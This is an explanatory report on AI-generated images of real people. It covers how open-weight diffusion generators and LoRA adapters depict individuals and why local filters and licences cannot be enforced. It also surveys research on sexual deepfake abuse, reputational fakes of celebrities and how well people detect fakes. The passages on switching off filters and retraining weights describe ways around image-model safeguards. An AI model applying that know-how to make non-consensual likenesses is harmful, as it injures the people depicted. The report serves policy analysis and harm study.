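# Realistic AI images of real people: open-weight generators without restrictions, the harms, and how other providers restrict them

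## How image generators depict real people, and what open weights change

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a new picture. Current generators can produce pictures that are hard to tell from photographs, and many can show a real person in a scene that never happened. A realistic synthetic or altered picture of an identifiable real person is usually called a deepfake. People make deepfakes for satire, film, advertising and amusement, but also to fabricate nude pictures of real people, show politicians in invented scandals, and commit fraud using a familiar person's likeness.

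Whether anyone can stop the harmful uses depends heavily on where the generator runs. Companies such as OpenAI and Google host theirs on their own servers, so they receive every request and can refuse it. Other developers publish their models' "weights", the billions of learned numbers that determine what the program draws. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model without its developer's involvement. Stable Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, brought open-weight image generation to a wide public in 2022. Its best-known successors include the FLUX models from the German company Black Forest Labs.

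### From noise to a picture

According to *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026), most open-weight image generators in wide use are diffusion models. To build one, developers collect a huge number of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and add random noise to each, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely. They then train a neural network to estimate the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption.

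One common version, rectified flow, underlies the open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev], according to Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). It mixes picture and noise in a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

Here x is the original picture as a long list of numbers, ε is an equally long list of random numbers, and t is the share of noise, from 0 (the original picture) to 1 (pure noise). The direction from the picture to the noise is ε − x. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and estimates that direction. After each estimate, the training program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the next one more accurate. Many different pictures could have produced the same mixture, so the best estimate is an average over the plausible ones. A caption such as "a red bicycle in the snow" leaves far fewer plausible pictures.

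To generate a picture, the program reverses this process, starting from fresh noise and using the user's prompt in place of the caption. The network estimates the direction towards noise, the program takes a small step in the opposite direction, and this repeats until t reaches 0. Broad shapes such as a head or a horizon form early, and details such as pores, fabric and lettering form late. In Nvidia's speed tests of one open-weight model, the base version used 50 steps per picture and a faster version used 16, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into numbers that the image network uses at every step.

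The generator normally produces a new picture rather than a copy of a stored photograph, and different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. A deepfake made from a prompt alone therefore usually has no original that a journalist or victim could find to disprove it.

Some newer models don't use noise. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, which appeared in November 2026, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* describes an open model from the Chinese company Tencent that works the same way. The difference matters little for likenesses, because these models also learn their associations from pictures paired with words.

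### How a particular person gets into the picture

The oldest way to generate a picture of a real person is to put their name in the prompt. A photograph of a president on a news site usually has the president's name in its caption, and a training collection drawn from the web may contain thousands of such pairs. From these, the network learns to associate the name with the face, just as it learns to associate the word "zebra" with stripes. A prompt containing the name then leads it to generate pictures with that face. This ability is a by-product of ordinary training, so nobody has to program a list of celebrities.

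It also works better for famous people. The model learns too little about a person who appears in very few captioned photographs, so a prompt with that person's name will tend to produce a stranger. The early misuse of Stable Diffusion followed this pattern. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which traces the history of sexual deepfakes, reports that people first used the model mainly to fabricate images of celebrities.

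Adapters removed that limit. An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that teaches an existing model a new subject, such as a product, a drawing style or one person's face. The most common kind goes by the name LoRA, for low-rank adaptation, and rests on a piece of linear algebra. An image network consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers by which the program multiplies its data. Take one such matrix, W, with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. It contains 9,437,184 numbers, and a large model has many matrices like it. Retraining all of them demands a great deal of memory. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

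W′ = W + BA

B has 3,072 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 3,072 columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank. For r = 16, B and A contain 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 together, about 1% of the 9,437,184 in W.

This saving limits what the adapter can change. Every column of BA is a weighted sum of the 16 columns of B, so the adapter can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions. That is too few to teach a network to draw from scratch, but it is enough for a single face because the adapter has to supply only what is particular to that person. The original weights already cover the rest, such as how skin reflects light, how a head looks from below, and how a raincoat hangs.

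*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that LoRA training updates only the small matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. An adapter can therefore be shared as a separate file, which a user can add to a model or remove. FLUX 3 Image Klein, for example, has 5.6 billion parameters, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at standard precision. An adapter covering the whole model at the proportion calculated above would take up a little over 100 megabytes, about the size of a short video. One person can train an adapter and thousands can use it without needing a photograph of the subject.

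Depicting a real person also takes fewer photographs than it used to. Kamachee and colleagues recount that in September 2022 researchers released a method for teaching an image model a new subject from a handful of photographs. The pictures on a social media account or in a school yearbook were then enough, so the possible targets widened from public figures to anyone with a small presence online.

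The newest way to depict a real person needs no training. Many generators can now also edit photographs. The user supplies a photograph with the prompt, the program converts the photograph into numbers, and the network uses those numbers as it builds the new picture. The face stays the same while the setting, clothes or pose change. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference pictures in one request. H3-Image, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, accepts up to 16, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights* (2026).

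Developers work hard to keep faces recognisable because customers pay for it. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) advertises a model with "high reference fidelity" and suggests it for virtual try-on by millions of shoppers, who want to see themselves in the clothes. But the network cannot distinguish a user's own photograph from one of somebody else, so the same fidelity applies to both. A developer could remove this ability only by giving up the product, so the remaining options are to control the scene in which the person appears or to check that the person has agreed.

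People can therefore generate images of private individuals, and there is direct evidence that they do. Hawkins and colleagues examined adapters that users had published for download and found subjects ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. This limits one of the simplest safeguards, a list of blocked names. A company can list heads of state and film stars, but not everyone who has ever appeared in a photograph, and a user can upload a photograph of someone without naming them.

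### Where a request goes

Someone who uses a hosted service sends the prompt, and any reference photograph, to the company's servers. Software there can check both before the generator starts, and check the finished image before the user sees it. The company can refuse at either point. It can also keep a record of requests, which can show a pattern that a single portrait request would not, such as two hundred requests about the same woman.

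DALL·E 2, which OpenAI opened to users in April 2022, shows how many ways an operator can control a model it hosts. Kamachee and colleagues list registration with a verified e-mail address, filters on prompts (some for celebrity names) and on finished images, suspension of suspicious accounts, and continual behind-the-scenes changes as new problems came up. All of these measures depend on the model staying on OpenAI's machines.

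A user can download an open-weight model, typically from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, and then run it without an internet connection. The prompt, reference photograph and result all stay on the user's own disk, so nobody else can see the request or refuse it. Black Forest Labs says open-weight models "can be deployed independently without oversight from the original developer", in some cases on consumer hardware. Its FLUX 3 Image Klein, which the company optimised for gaming graphics cards and laptops, takes under nine seconds per picture on one such card.

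Other open-weight models are too large to run on a home computer. The developers of Ming-Image-0.2-Design, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group, tested it on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Faisal (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design*, expects most people to use it through somebody's server. The server's operator would then see the requests, but might not be the developer and might not want to refuse any. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers publish a model, users of sharing sites modify it for sexual content, and others build the modified versions into "nudifier" applications, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Customers of these applications may not know what open weights are.

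Mistakes are also harder to undo with open weights. If OpenAI discovers that its service draws something it should not, it can change the service for every user at once. A developer of open weights can publish a better version and ask sharing sites to delete the old one, but it cannot reach the copies already on private disks. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that a full withdrawal is impossible. The developer therefore has to get its decisions right by the day of release, while the operator of a hosted service can revise them every week.

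The boundary is between forms of access, so one model can be on both sides of it. Black Forest Labs offers FLUX 3 Image Klein both as a download and as a service on its own servers, and MiniMax does the same with H3-Image. Black Forest Labs' faster FLUX 3.1 Image, from December 2026, falls in between. The public can use it through the company's servers, and businesses can license the weights and run them on their own infrastructure, so the developer at least knows who its licensees are.

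DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion came out four months apart in 2022, the first as a hosted service and the second with open weights. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers later got some sexual content past OpenAI's safeguards, but they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make sexual images of particular people at scale. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for doing so. Open weights don't fully explain this difference. OpenAI had filtered sexual material out of its training images, while Stability AI had trained on a loosely curated collection from the web that contained a lot of it. Outsiders can also study how people use a downloadable model from the files and images they share, whereas only OpenAI has the full record of what people asked DALL·E 2 to make.

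### What "without restrictions" can mean

People who call an open-weight generator unrestricted may mean that its licence doesn't prohibit a given use, that no working filter checks its inputs and outputs, or that the developer hasn't suppressed anything in the weights themselves. A model can be unrestricted in one of these senses and restricted in the others, and people arguing about "uncensored" models often switch between the senses.

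Licences vary widely. Ant Group released Ming-Image-0.2-Design under the MIT licence, according to TechNode's *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work* (2026). This short licence, common in software, lets anyone use, modify and sell the work and lists no forbidden uses, though criminal law still applies to the user. Nvidia published Nemotron-Labs-Image for non-commercial research and evaluation only. MiniMax wrote its own community licence for H3-Image.

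Users who accept a model's licence promise to follow its rules, but nothing in the weights makes them do so. Stable Diffusion came with a licence and a user agreement in 2022, and Kamachee and colleagues judge such terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. But Black Forest Labs describes the licences on its most capable open-weight models as enforceable. These licences forbid unlawful use and require filters, and the company reports that it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models.

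The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different users. If a business offers a FLUX model to the public, a lawyer can write to the business, its bank and usually a hosting provider. An anonymous person running the model on a graphics card at home gives the developer no name and sends it no data, so the developer has no means of enforcing the licence against them. Many open-weight models have rules that their developers likewise cannot enforce against private use.

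Filters are separate programs that run before or after the generator. Stability AI shipped Stable Diffusion with a classifier meant to block sexual images, but users who had downloaded the system could easily switch it off. This is true of any filter on a private machine, because whoever controls the computer decides which programs run on it. A company can enforce a filter only on its own servers. Filters are still useful to firms that want them, such as one building a children's drawing app on an open-weight model, and Black Forest Labs supplies filters for such deployers. But they don't stop the people who cause the worst harm, because those people don't want a filter.

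Developers can also build restrictions into the weights, so that everyone who downloads the file gets them too. They can leave nude pictures out of the training data, or retrain the finished model so that it no longer produces certain content on request. Stable Diffusion's first versions had almost no such restrictions. Black Forest Labs filtered the data and retrained its FLUX.2 models to resist sexual requests, but says its evaluation did not measure how well these measures withstand deliberate modification, for instance by an adapter. This caveat is needed because, as the formula above shows, anyone who can add BA to W can shift the weights toward outputs the developer tried to block.

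Suppression also tends to target types of scenes rather than particular people. Black Forest Labs retrains its models to suppress non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent, and sexual images of children. A model that never produces such images may still generate a picture of a named politician accepting a bribe, with no restriction in its licence, software or weights to prevent it. Such a model is among the safer ones for fake nudes but unrestricted for forged news pictures.

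### From DALL·E 2 to the open-weight models of late 2026

Hosted and open-weight generators have developed side by side since 2022. Artificial Analysis' public *Text to Image Leaderboard* covers the whole period and converts people's votes between pairs of pictures into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The ratings below come from an edition whose newest entries date from September 2026.

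| Model | Developer | Release | Access | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | OpenAI | April 2022 | hosted | 542 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Stability AI | August 2022 | open weights | 455 (version 1.5) |
| DALL·E 3 | OpenAI | September 2023 | hosted | 776 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Black Forest Labs | August 2024 | open weights | 841 |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | hosted | 1,010 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Black Forest Labs | November 2025 | open weights | 1,000 |
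| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | September 2026 | open weights | 1,035 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | September 2026 | hosted | 1,195 |

The general press took notice with FLUX.1. At the end of August 2024, CBS News' *A new AI tool creates hyperrealistic photos. Can you tell the difference?* introduced it as a free generator of hyperrealistic images and one of the most powerful of that summer's new tools. Its [dev] version rates above DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier. FLUX.2 [dev] rates ten points below GPT Image 1, a hosted OpenAI model released seven months before it. Qwen-Image-2.1, the highest-rated open-weight model in that edition, rates between OpenAI's models of April and December 2025. Open-weight models thus reach the ratings of OpenAI's hosted models roughly a year later.

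The lead among open-weight models changed hands repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein on 15 October and ranked it ahead of larger open-weight models in its own evaluations. MiniMax released H3-Image in November. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026) that by 12 November H3-Image led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis for both generation and editing. The weights of Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image and Ant Group's Ming-Image-0.2-Design appeared on 25 November. Faisal reported that within days Ming-Image-0.2-Design ranked first among open-weight models for text-to-image generation and 24th overall, about 169 points behind the best hosted model.

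Faisal interprets this as a fast-closing gap, and writes that open models trailed by a far wider margin a year earlier. In October 2025, Tencent's open HunyuanImage 3.0 took first place on a different public leaderboard, LMArena, ahead of Google's hosted model of the time. On Artificial Analysis, however, the gap was 160 points in the September edition and 169 in late November. With either gap, voters would prefer the best hosted model a little more than seven times in ten. Open-weight models have become much better in absolute terms, but it is harder to say whether they are catching up.

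The models at the top of the table may not be the best at depicting real people, because the votes measure which picture people like better, not how well it resembles a particular person. Ming-Image-0.2-Design, for example, specializes in product pictures and interface mockups. Users also keep using old models after better ones arrive. Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks last of the 165 entries in the September edition, yet Hugging Face was recording more than three million downloads of it a month around the start of 2025, when Hawkins and colleagues did their research. Surely some of those downloads were automatic and most of the uses were harmless. But a model from 2022, with a filter that anyone can switch off and almost nothing suppressed in its weights, was still among the most popular image generators in the world, and its developer could not recall it.

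## Harm to the people depicted: sexual images and damaged reputations

A fabricated sexual image can humiliate and frighten the person depicted, even when viewers know it is fake. Other fabricated images can persuade people that the person did something they never did. Every major provider forbids sexual images of minors, so the disagreements over what generators should allow are about images of adults.

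### How many adults, and which ones

The newest large survey covers more than 7,200 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University asked respondents whether anyone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without their consent, shared such an image, or threatened to release one. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% had experienced at least one of these since turning 18. The rate in Australia was 7.7%.

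Earlier estimates for adults ranged from about 1.8% to 14.1%, according to *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026). The estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. Umbach, Henry and Beard surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023 for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), and 8.0% said that someone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way. The question covered ordinary photo editing as well as AI. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) cites another paper, apparently from the same survey, that put the rate for AI-made images at 2.2%. The review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* attributes the shortage of firm figures partly to studies that count deepfakes together with other abuse, such as leaking genuine photographs.

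Some of the increase from 2.2% in 2023 to 7% in the newest survey is probably real, since the tools became much easier to use. But the two surveys covered different countries and recruited respondents through different companies, so the figures don't establish that the rate tripled. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes what is probably the newer survey, with 7,231 respondents from a market research firm's online panels. Such panels measure rare experiences poorly. If 2% of respondents answered three yes-or-no questions at random, seven in eight of them would say yes at least once, which alone would add nearly two percentage points to the total.

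The newer survey also appears to be part of a project that Google funded and whose researchers include members of Google's Trust & Safety team, according to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*. Google sells image generators and would presumably prefer a low figure, but one in fifteen is not low, so the funding gives little reason to suspect that the researchers understated the problem.

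Men reported the abuse more than twice as often as women, 10.2% compared with 3.8%. In the ten-country survey, men were also more likely to report altered images (9.4%) than women (6.6%). Hedrih reports that people who admitted to sharing sexual deepfakes more often said the pictures showed men (56%) than women (41%). By contrast, Flynn and colleagues cite media and cybersecurity reports in which women make up about 99% of the people in pornographic deepfake videos online.

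Both patterns can be real, because surveys and websites capture different events. Survey respondents can report a threat in a private chat or a crude joke among friends, while websites host what strangers want to look at. One Australian man in the ten-country survey described the image abuse he experienced as army friends having a laugh. Surveys also miss abuse that the victim doesn't know about. A woman who is unaware that a classmate posted a fake of her on a forum will answer no, so the 3.8% figure includes only women who found out.

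In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from one board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Users of the board upload a photograph of someone and ask others to make a sexual fake. The researchers identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people and estimated that 55.8% showed private individuals. They defined celebrities broadly, including any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. The software that sorted the pictures was right in 88 of 100 test cases, so it is uncertain whether private individuals were really the majority. But users also asked for fakes of private people nearly three times as often as for fakes of celebrities.

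Cui and colleagues compare their figure of 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and infer a large shift towards ordinary people as targets. Part of the difference comes from the choice of site, because a leading marketplace that earlier researchers studied allowed only celebrities as targets. A shift towards ordinary people is still plausible, because a single photograph of the target is now enough to make a fake.

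The person responsible is usually someone the victim knows. In the ten-country survey, nearly half the victims of image abuse of any kind named a current or former partner. Among Hedrih's respondents, 3.2% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake, most often of a current or former partner. The share who admitted this was 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. Those who made the pictures mostly said they wanted to try the technology or show off, and those who shared them mostly called it fun or a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation.

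### What happens to the victims

Almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Women reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety. In the ten-country survey, which covered genuine photographs as well as fakes, 33.4% of all victims reported harm to their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report this harm, and twice as likely to say that the same person had abused them in other ways. Counting victims therefore understates women's share of the harm.

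To learn how a fake differs from a leaked photograph, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims, 11 of them women, and 10 people who had made or shared such images or threatened to. The sample is too small to show how common any consequence is, but it does show how the damage proceeds. Victims described anxiety, depression, shame and heavy drinking, much as victims of leaked photographs do. Several also changed how they lived. One, whom the researchers call Kim, left social media and group chats and found it hard to be in a room with other people. She had also received threats that someone would come to her workplace and kill her mother.

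Unlike victims of real images, victims of fakes had to prove that the pictures did not show them. A man sent another interviewee, Stella, fake images he had made of her and told her that they showed her and that nobody else would know whether they did. She dreaded explaining herself to a male police officer and could not think how the police would establish whether the images were real.

Work was another common worry. Someone posted fake images of a woman called Taylor under her name on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual pictures of themselves. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side job. Ashanti, facing an employer's background check, wondered how she would explain such an image in a corporate office and whether someone might still find it in twenty years. Neither woman described losing a job over a fake, but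 both described a risk they could not eliminate because they had no way of knowing who had kept a copy.

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes what happened to Riya (a pseudonym), a 23-year-old student in Rajshahi who was active in several voluntary organisations. Fellow students circulated sexual images with her face in them, and the images soon reached her friends and relatives. People pressed her to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to leave university. Riya considered going to the police, but she doubted they could find the culprits and feared a complaint would attract press attention.

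Other people reacted to the pictures by treating Riya as the one who had done something shameful, and their reaction pushed her out. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* explains that women bear a heavier burden because communities already police their sexuality, so a fabricated image can lead to ostracism that a man in the same position seldom faces. Some of the public also sees little wrong with sexual deepfakes. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. About a quarter accepted, or felt neutral about, making, viewing, sharing or selling a sexual deepfake of someone who had not consented. Crest Advisory, the consultancy that ran the survey, warns against generalising from it to the whole population.

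In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of people who had experienced some form of image abuse had neither told anyone nor reported it. For every action the survey listed, from confronting the perpetrator to reporting the image, more of the victims who tried it found it unhelpful than helpful.

### Women in politics and public life

Politicians cannot keep their photographs off the internet, so they are a useful test of who becomes a target when everyone's picture is equally available. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked all 5,872 sitting members of the European Union's national parliaments. He could link 138 women, from 22 countries, and nine men to deepfake pornography, or one woman in fourteen and about one man in five hundred. After adjusting for age, migration background, prominence, political leaning and national law, he estimates that women were 33 times as likely as men to appear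 in it.

Shultz's count covers members "depicted in or associated with" such material, not only those shown in finished fakes. He also describes "gateways", pages that pair a politician's biography and ordinary photographs with a direct link to a nudifier application. The 138 may therefore include women for whom no finished fake was on display. These pages are still harmful in themselves because they make it easier for strangers to create nude fakes of a named member of parliament, and there is no obvious reason why the wider definition would produce so large a gap between women and men.

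The gap also supports the explanation for the survey results. Shultz searched for publicly visible material, as a stranger would, and found that the people depicted were almost all women. Exposure continued even after removal. Google searches still returned 47 records from one large deepfake site's address more than a month after the site was seized.

In late 2025, more than 640 women in public roles from 119 countries answered a survey for a United Nations report, according to Euronews' *AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* (2026). Of these women, 6% had experienced deepfakes or other manipulated images, 12% had had personal images shared without their consent, and 27% had received unwanted sexual advances or intimate images. The UN report describes the attacks as often deliberate, coordinated, and intended to silence women and undermine their credibility.

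It is much harder to establish how many women leave public life because of a fake. The Independent's *Online violence and deepfakes push women out of work, survey finds* (2026) covers what seems to be the same survey and reports that online violence is driving many women out of their jobs and public roles. But that conclusion covers all online violence, including unwanted messages, and women experienced most of the other forms far more often than deepfakes. The survey supports the weaker claim that fabricated images are one of several forms of abuse used in campaigns that make some women withdraw.

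### How a clothed picture damages a reputation

A fake picture can damage someone's reputation without showing nudity, because it looks like proof of a claim that would otherwise be gossip. If someone writes that a singer is ill or that an actor is cheating, most readers will ask how the writer knows. A photograph seems to settle the question, because people assume it shows something that really happened.

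Dupré's *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (November 2026) documented accounts on the social network X that profited from altering genuine paparazzi photographs of celebrities with AI and adding invented stories. On 2 November, one account posted pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus looking dangerously thin and blamed a divorce. A week later, it posted a picture of her several sizes larger, made by putting her face on a photograph of the writer and actress Lena Dunham, and asked how her body had changed so fast. An altered picture of the singer Billie Eilish had a cigarette in place of her water bottle. Other pictures showed the model Kendall Jenner pregnant and carrying a bottle of liquor.

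These pictures convince people because most of each one is real. The street, the light and usually the clothes come from an actual photograph, and the forger changes only what the false story requires. This also makes the fakes easier to expose, because the original photographs exist. Dupré found several through reverse-image searches, which look for earlier copies of a picture. One fake showed Cyrus kissing a "mystery woman". In the original, Cyrus was kissing her fiancé, whom the forger had replaced with a woman in the same outfit.

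Money seems to be the motive. The accounts were verified, which lets them earn a share of X's revenue when a post spreads, and many commented on one another's posts in a way that suggested coordination. Other forgers use celebrities to advertise synthetic nudes. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* describes AI-generated women on Instagram who appear in bed with the basketball player LeBron James or the actor Dwayne Johnson. The pictures carry no AI label, and the accounts direct viewers to a site that sells the nudes. One such account posted three pictures of its AI-generated woman in a gym with the actor John Cena and drew more than 3.2 million likes, according to Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes*. The likes show that such pictures can reach a large audience, though not whether viewers believed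 them.

A fake can do damage even if it shows no misconduct. In October 2026 the actress Mia Goth filed for divorce from the actor Shia LaBeouf. Days later an Instagram account called miagoth_ posted an AI-generated picture of her in a T-shirt with the words "My ex is my biggest fan". The account had about one million followers and a blue verification badge, according to The News International's *Mia Goth’s rep address viral 'my ex is my biggest fan' image* (2026). It called itself a fan page, but several news outlets treated the picture as Goth's own comment on the divorce. Her representative told The Verge that she uses no social media and that her team had filed multiple complaints with Instagram, as Bryant reports in *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her* (2026).

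A rule about image content would probably not have stopped this, because a woman in a T-shirt with a joke on it is an innocuous request. The picture became harmful because of Goth's identity, the timing and the badge on the account, and only Goth's identity could be checked when the image was generated. The provider could have prevented it by refusing to depict Goth at all; otherwise, Instagram would have had to stop it.

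These cases show that false pictures of celebrities reach millions of people and deceive some of them, including journalists. They don't show how much the pictures lowered people's opinion of Cyrus or Goth, or whether the denials restored it. Measuring those effects requires a randomised experiment in which one group sees the false picture, a second sees it with a label or a later correction, a third doesn't see it, and all participants then rate the person.

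Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They varied the race and gender of the victim in a digitally generated nude image and measured how much blame and harm participants perceived. According to Flynn and colleagues' summary, participants judged male victims less harmed than female victims, and Black women less harmed than Asian or white women. The experiment measured reactions to victims of a deepfake, so it cannot show how much an image that viewers believe is real lowers their opinion of the person depicted, or how much a correction restores it.

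One reason for caution about corrections is that many people who saw the false picture may never see them. Suppose a correction reaches a third of the people who believed a false picture and convinces four in five of those it reaches. Almost three-quarters of the people who believed the picture still do. A more persuasive correction would help little, because most of them never saw the correction. A label on the picture has a better chance of reaching every viewer, provided that nobody crops it out or reposts an unlabelled copy.

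### Who can answer a false picture

Mia Goth had a representative, and entertainment journalists were ready to print the denial. Within days, anyone who searched for the story could learn that the picture was fake. This advantage was limited. Her team said the account was still posting fake images after the complaints. A celebrity who denied every false story would also have to do so constantly. The account that targeted Cyrus produced two incompatible stories about her body in one week.

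Private people have no such audience to address. Taylor had to correct her manager herself, in an uncomfortable conversation about sexual pictures, and could not do the same with everyone who had seen the page. For someone in her position, every denial also spreads the news that the pictures exist. Riya avoided the police partly for this reason.

A fake of a private person usually has a small audience, but it often consists of the people whose opinion matters most to the victim, such as parents, colleagues and neighbours. Kim, who works with young people in a small Australian town, feared that she could lose her job and her place in the town if even one person believed the images and reported her. A film star's public image rests on years of interviews and photographs that millions have seen, whereas a new employer may know nothing about an applicant except what a search returns.

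Private victims are also less visible to everyone else. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, fakes of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads, and the 50 most frequent celebrities accounted for 38% of the celebrity material. Pictures of private people rarely spread beyond the thread where they were first posted. Journalists and legislators therefore hear about the famous cases, even if most victims are private people.

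### Tracing a picture to its generator

For most harmful images, only the person who made them knows which generator produced them. The victim sees only the finished image. Many victims can only guess when a survey question asks whether someone used AI, and the surveys cannot establish which model it was. Dupré's reverse-image searches found the photographs that forgers had altered, but such searches cannot identify the program the forgers used.

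Investigators often cannot tell either. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares the evidence that sexual image abuse leaves with and without generative AI. In one hypothetical example, a man secretly films his girlfriend and publishes the recording after they separate. The video shows their shared flat and parts of his body, and the file may contain data from his camera. If he instead makes a fake from her public photographs, the picture contains no trace of him, and anyone with an internet connection could have made it. The file shows that the picture was generated only if the program embedded a mark saying so.

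More evidence may exist elsewhere, such as software and source photographs on the maker's computer, or records of requests on a company's server. But the police need a suspect before they can search a computer, and they need to know which service the maker used before they can request its records. If the maker ran an open-weight model at home, no company has records of the requests.

Researchers can still estimate which models made the items in a large collection. Cui and colleagues ran theirs through a commercial detector that ranks the models most likely to have made each item, and they accepted the top-ranked one. Of the 13,539 images that the detector identified as AI-generated, it attributed 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to FLUX. Of 8,203 videos, it attributed 66.5% to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan, both open-weight video models. Items attributed to these four make up a little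 under 58% of all 24,105 in the collection.

That is good evidence that people use open-weight models heavily for this purpose, but the percentage is uncertain because it relies on a detector's estimates. The detector also tends to classify photographs altered to undress someone as real, because most of the picture is real, so Cui and colleagues did not assign an origin to 2,363 such images. These make up 15% of the collection and come from the technique that needs only one photograph of the victim. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, accounted for 36.4% of the attributed celebrity images but only 18.2% of those showing private people, probably because so many ready-made adapters depict celebrities.

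The choice of forum matters even more, because people who can run models on their own machines gather there to fulfil other people's requests. Open-weight models were therefore always likely to dominate, and a sample from a hosted service would look very different. By one estimate that Cui and colleagues cite, the chatbot Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers, generated about three million sexualised images in eleven days, more than a hundred times the forum's whole collection. "Sexualised" is a looser category than the one Cui and colleagues use, but no plausible adjustment for that would make the forum representative of all harmful images.

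Even a perfect record of every picture's origin would not show how much harm open weights caused. Without Stable Diffusion, some of its users would have turned to a hosted service or older editing software, and others would have given up. Only the pictures that nobody would otherwise have made count as an effect of the release. The record could also understate the role of open weights, because a nudifier application built on a downloaded model but run on somebody's server would look like a hosted service. Pictures also do unequal damage, since one that reaches an employer may hurt its subject more than a hundred on a forum she never hears about.

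## Deception of the public: elections, fraud and doubt about real photographs

A fake picture of a well-known person can also harm people who don't appear in it, such as voters who believe it or savers who hand over money because of it. The harm depends on how many people see the picture, how many of them believe it, and how many believers then think or act differently. If a forged photograph of a candidate reaches a million voters, 70% of them think it is real, and one in a thousand of those believers votes differently as a result, the forgery shifts 700 votes. Psychologists have measured belief in some detail, and researchers have rough counts of what circulates. The one in a thousand is a guess, but the result depends on it just as much as on the other two numbers.

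### How well people recognise a fake

Most experiments on this question use strangers' faces. For *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) collected photographs of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and had ChatGPT make a matching fake of each. Then 115 people looked at one picture at a time, with the celebrity's name above it, and judged whether it was real. They were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. They correctly judged about 70% of the real photographs to be real but recognised only about 32% of the fakes.

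Knowing the celebrity's face helped people only with real photographs. The researchers estimate that people accepted 59% of these as genuine when they barely knew the face and 79% when they knew it very well. They spotted 34% of the fakes of unfamiliar celebrities and 29% of the fakes of familiar ones. Perhaps viewers recognise the person and so assume the picture is genuine. In a further experiment, 127 people saw two real, labelled photographs of the celebrity beside each picture. They spotted 56% of the fakes, but they also became more suspicious of real photographs and accepted only 62% of them.

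Kim and Kim (2026) got a very different result in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits of strangers, some real and some generated by ChatGPT or Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85.2% of the time on average. Accuracy fell with age. Among people using phones, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65.

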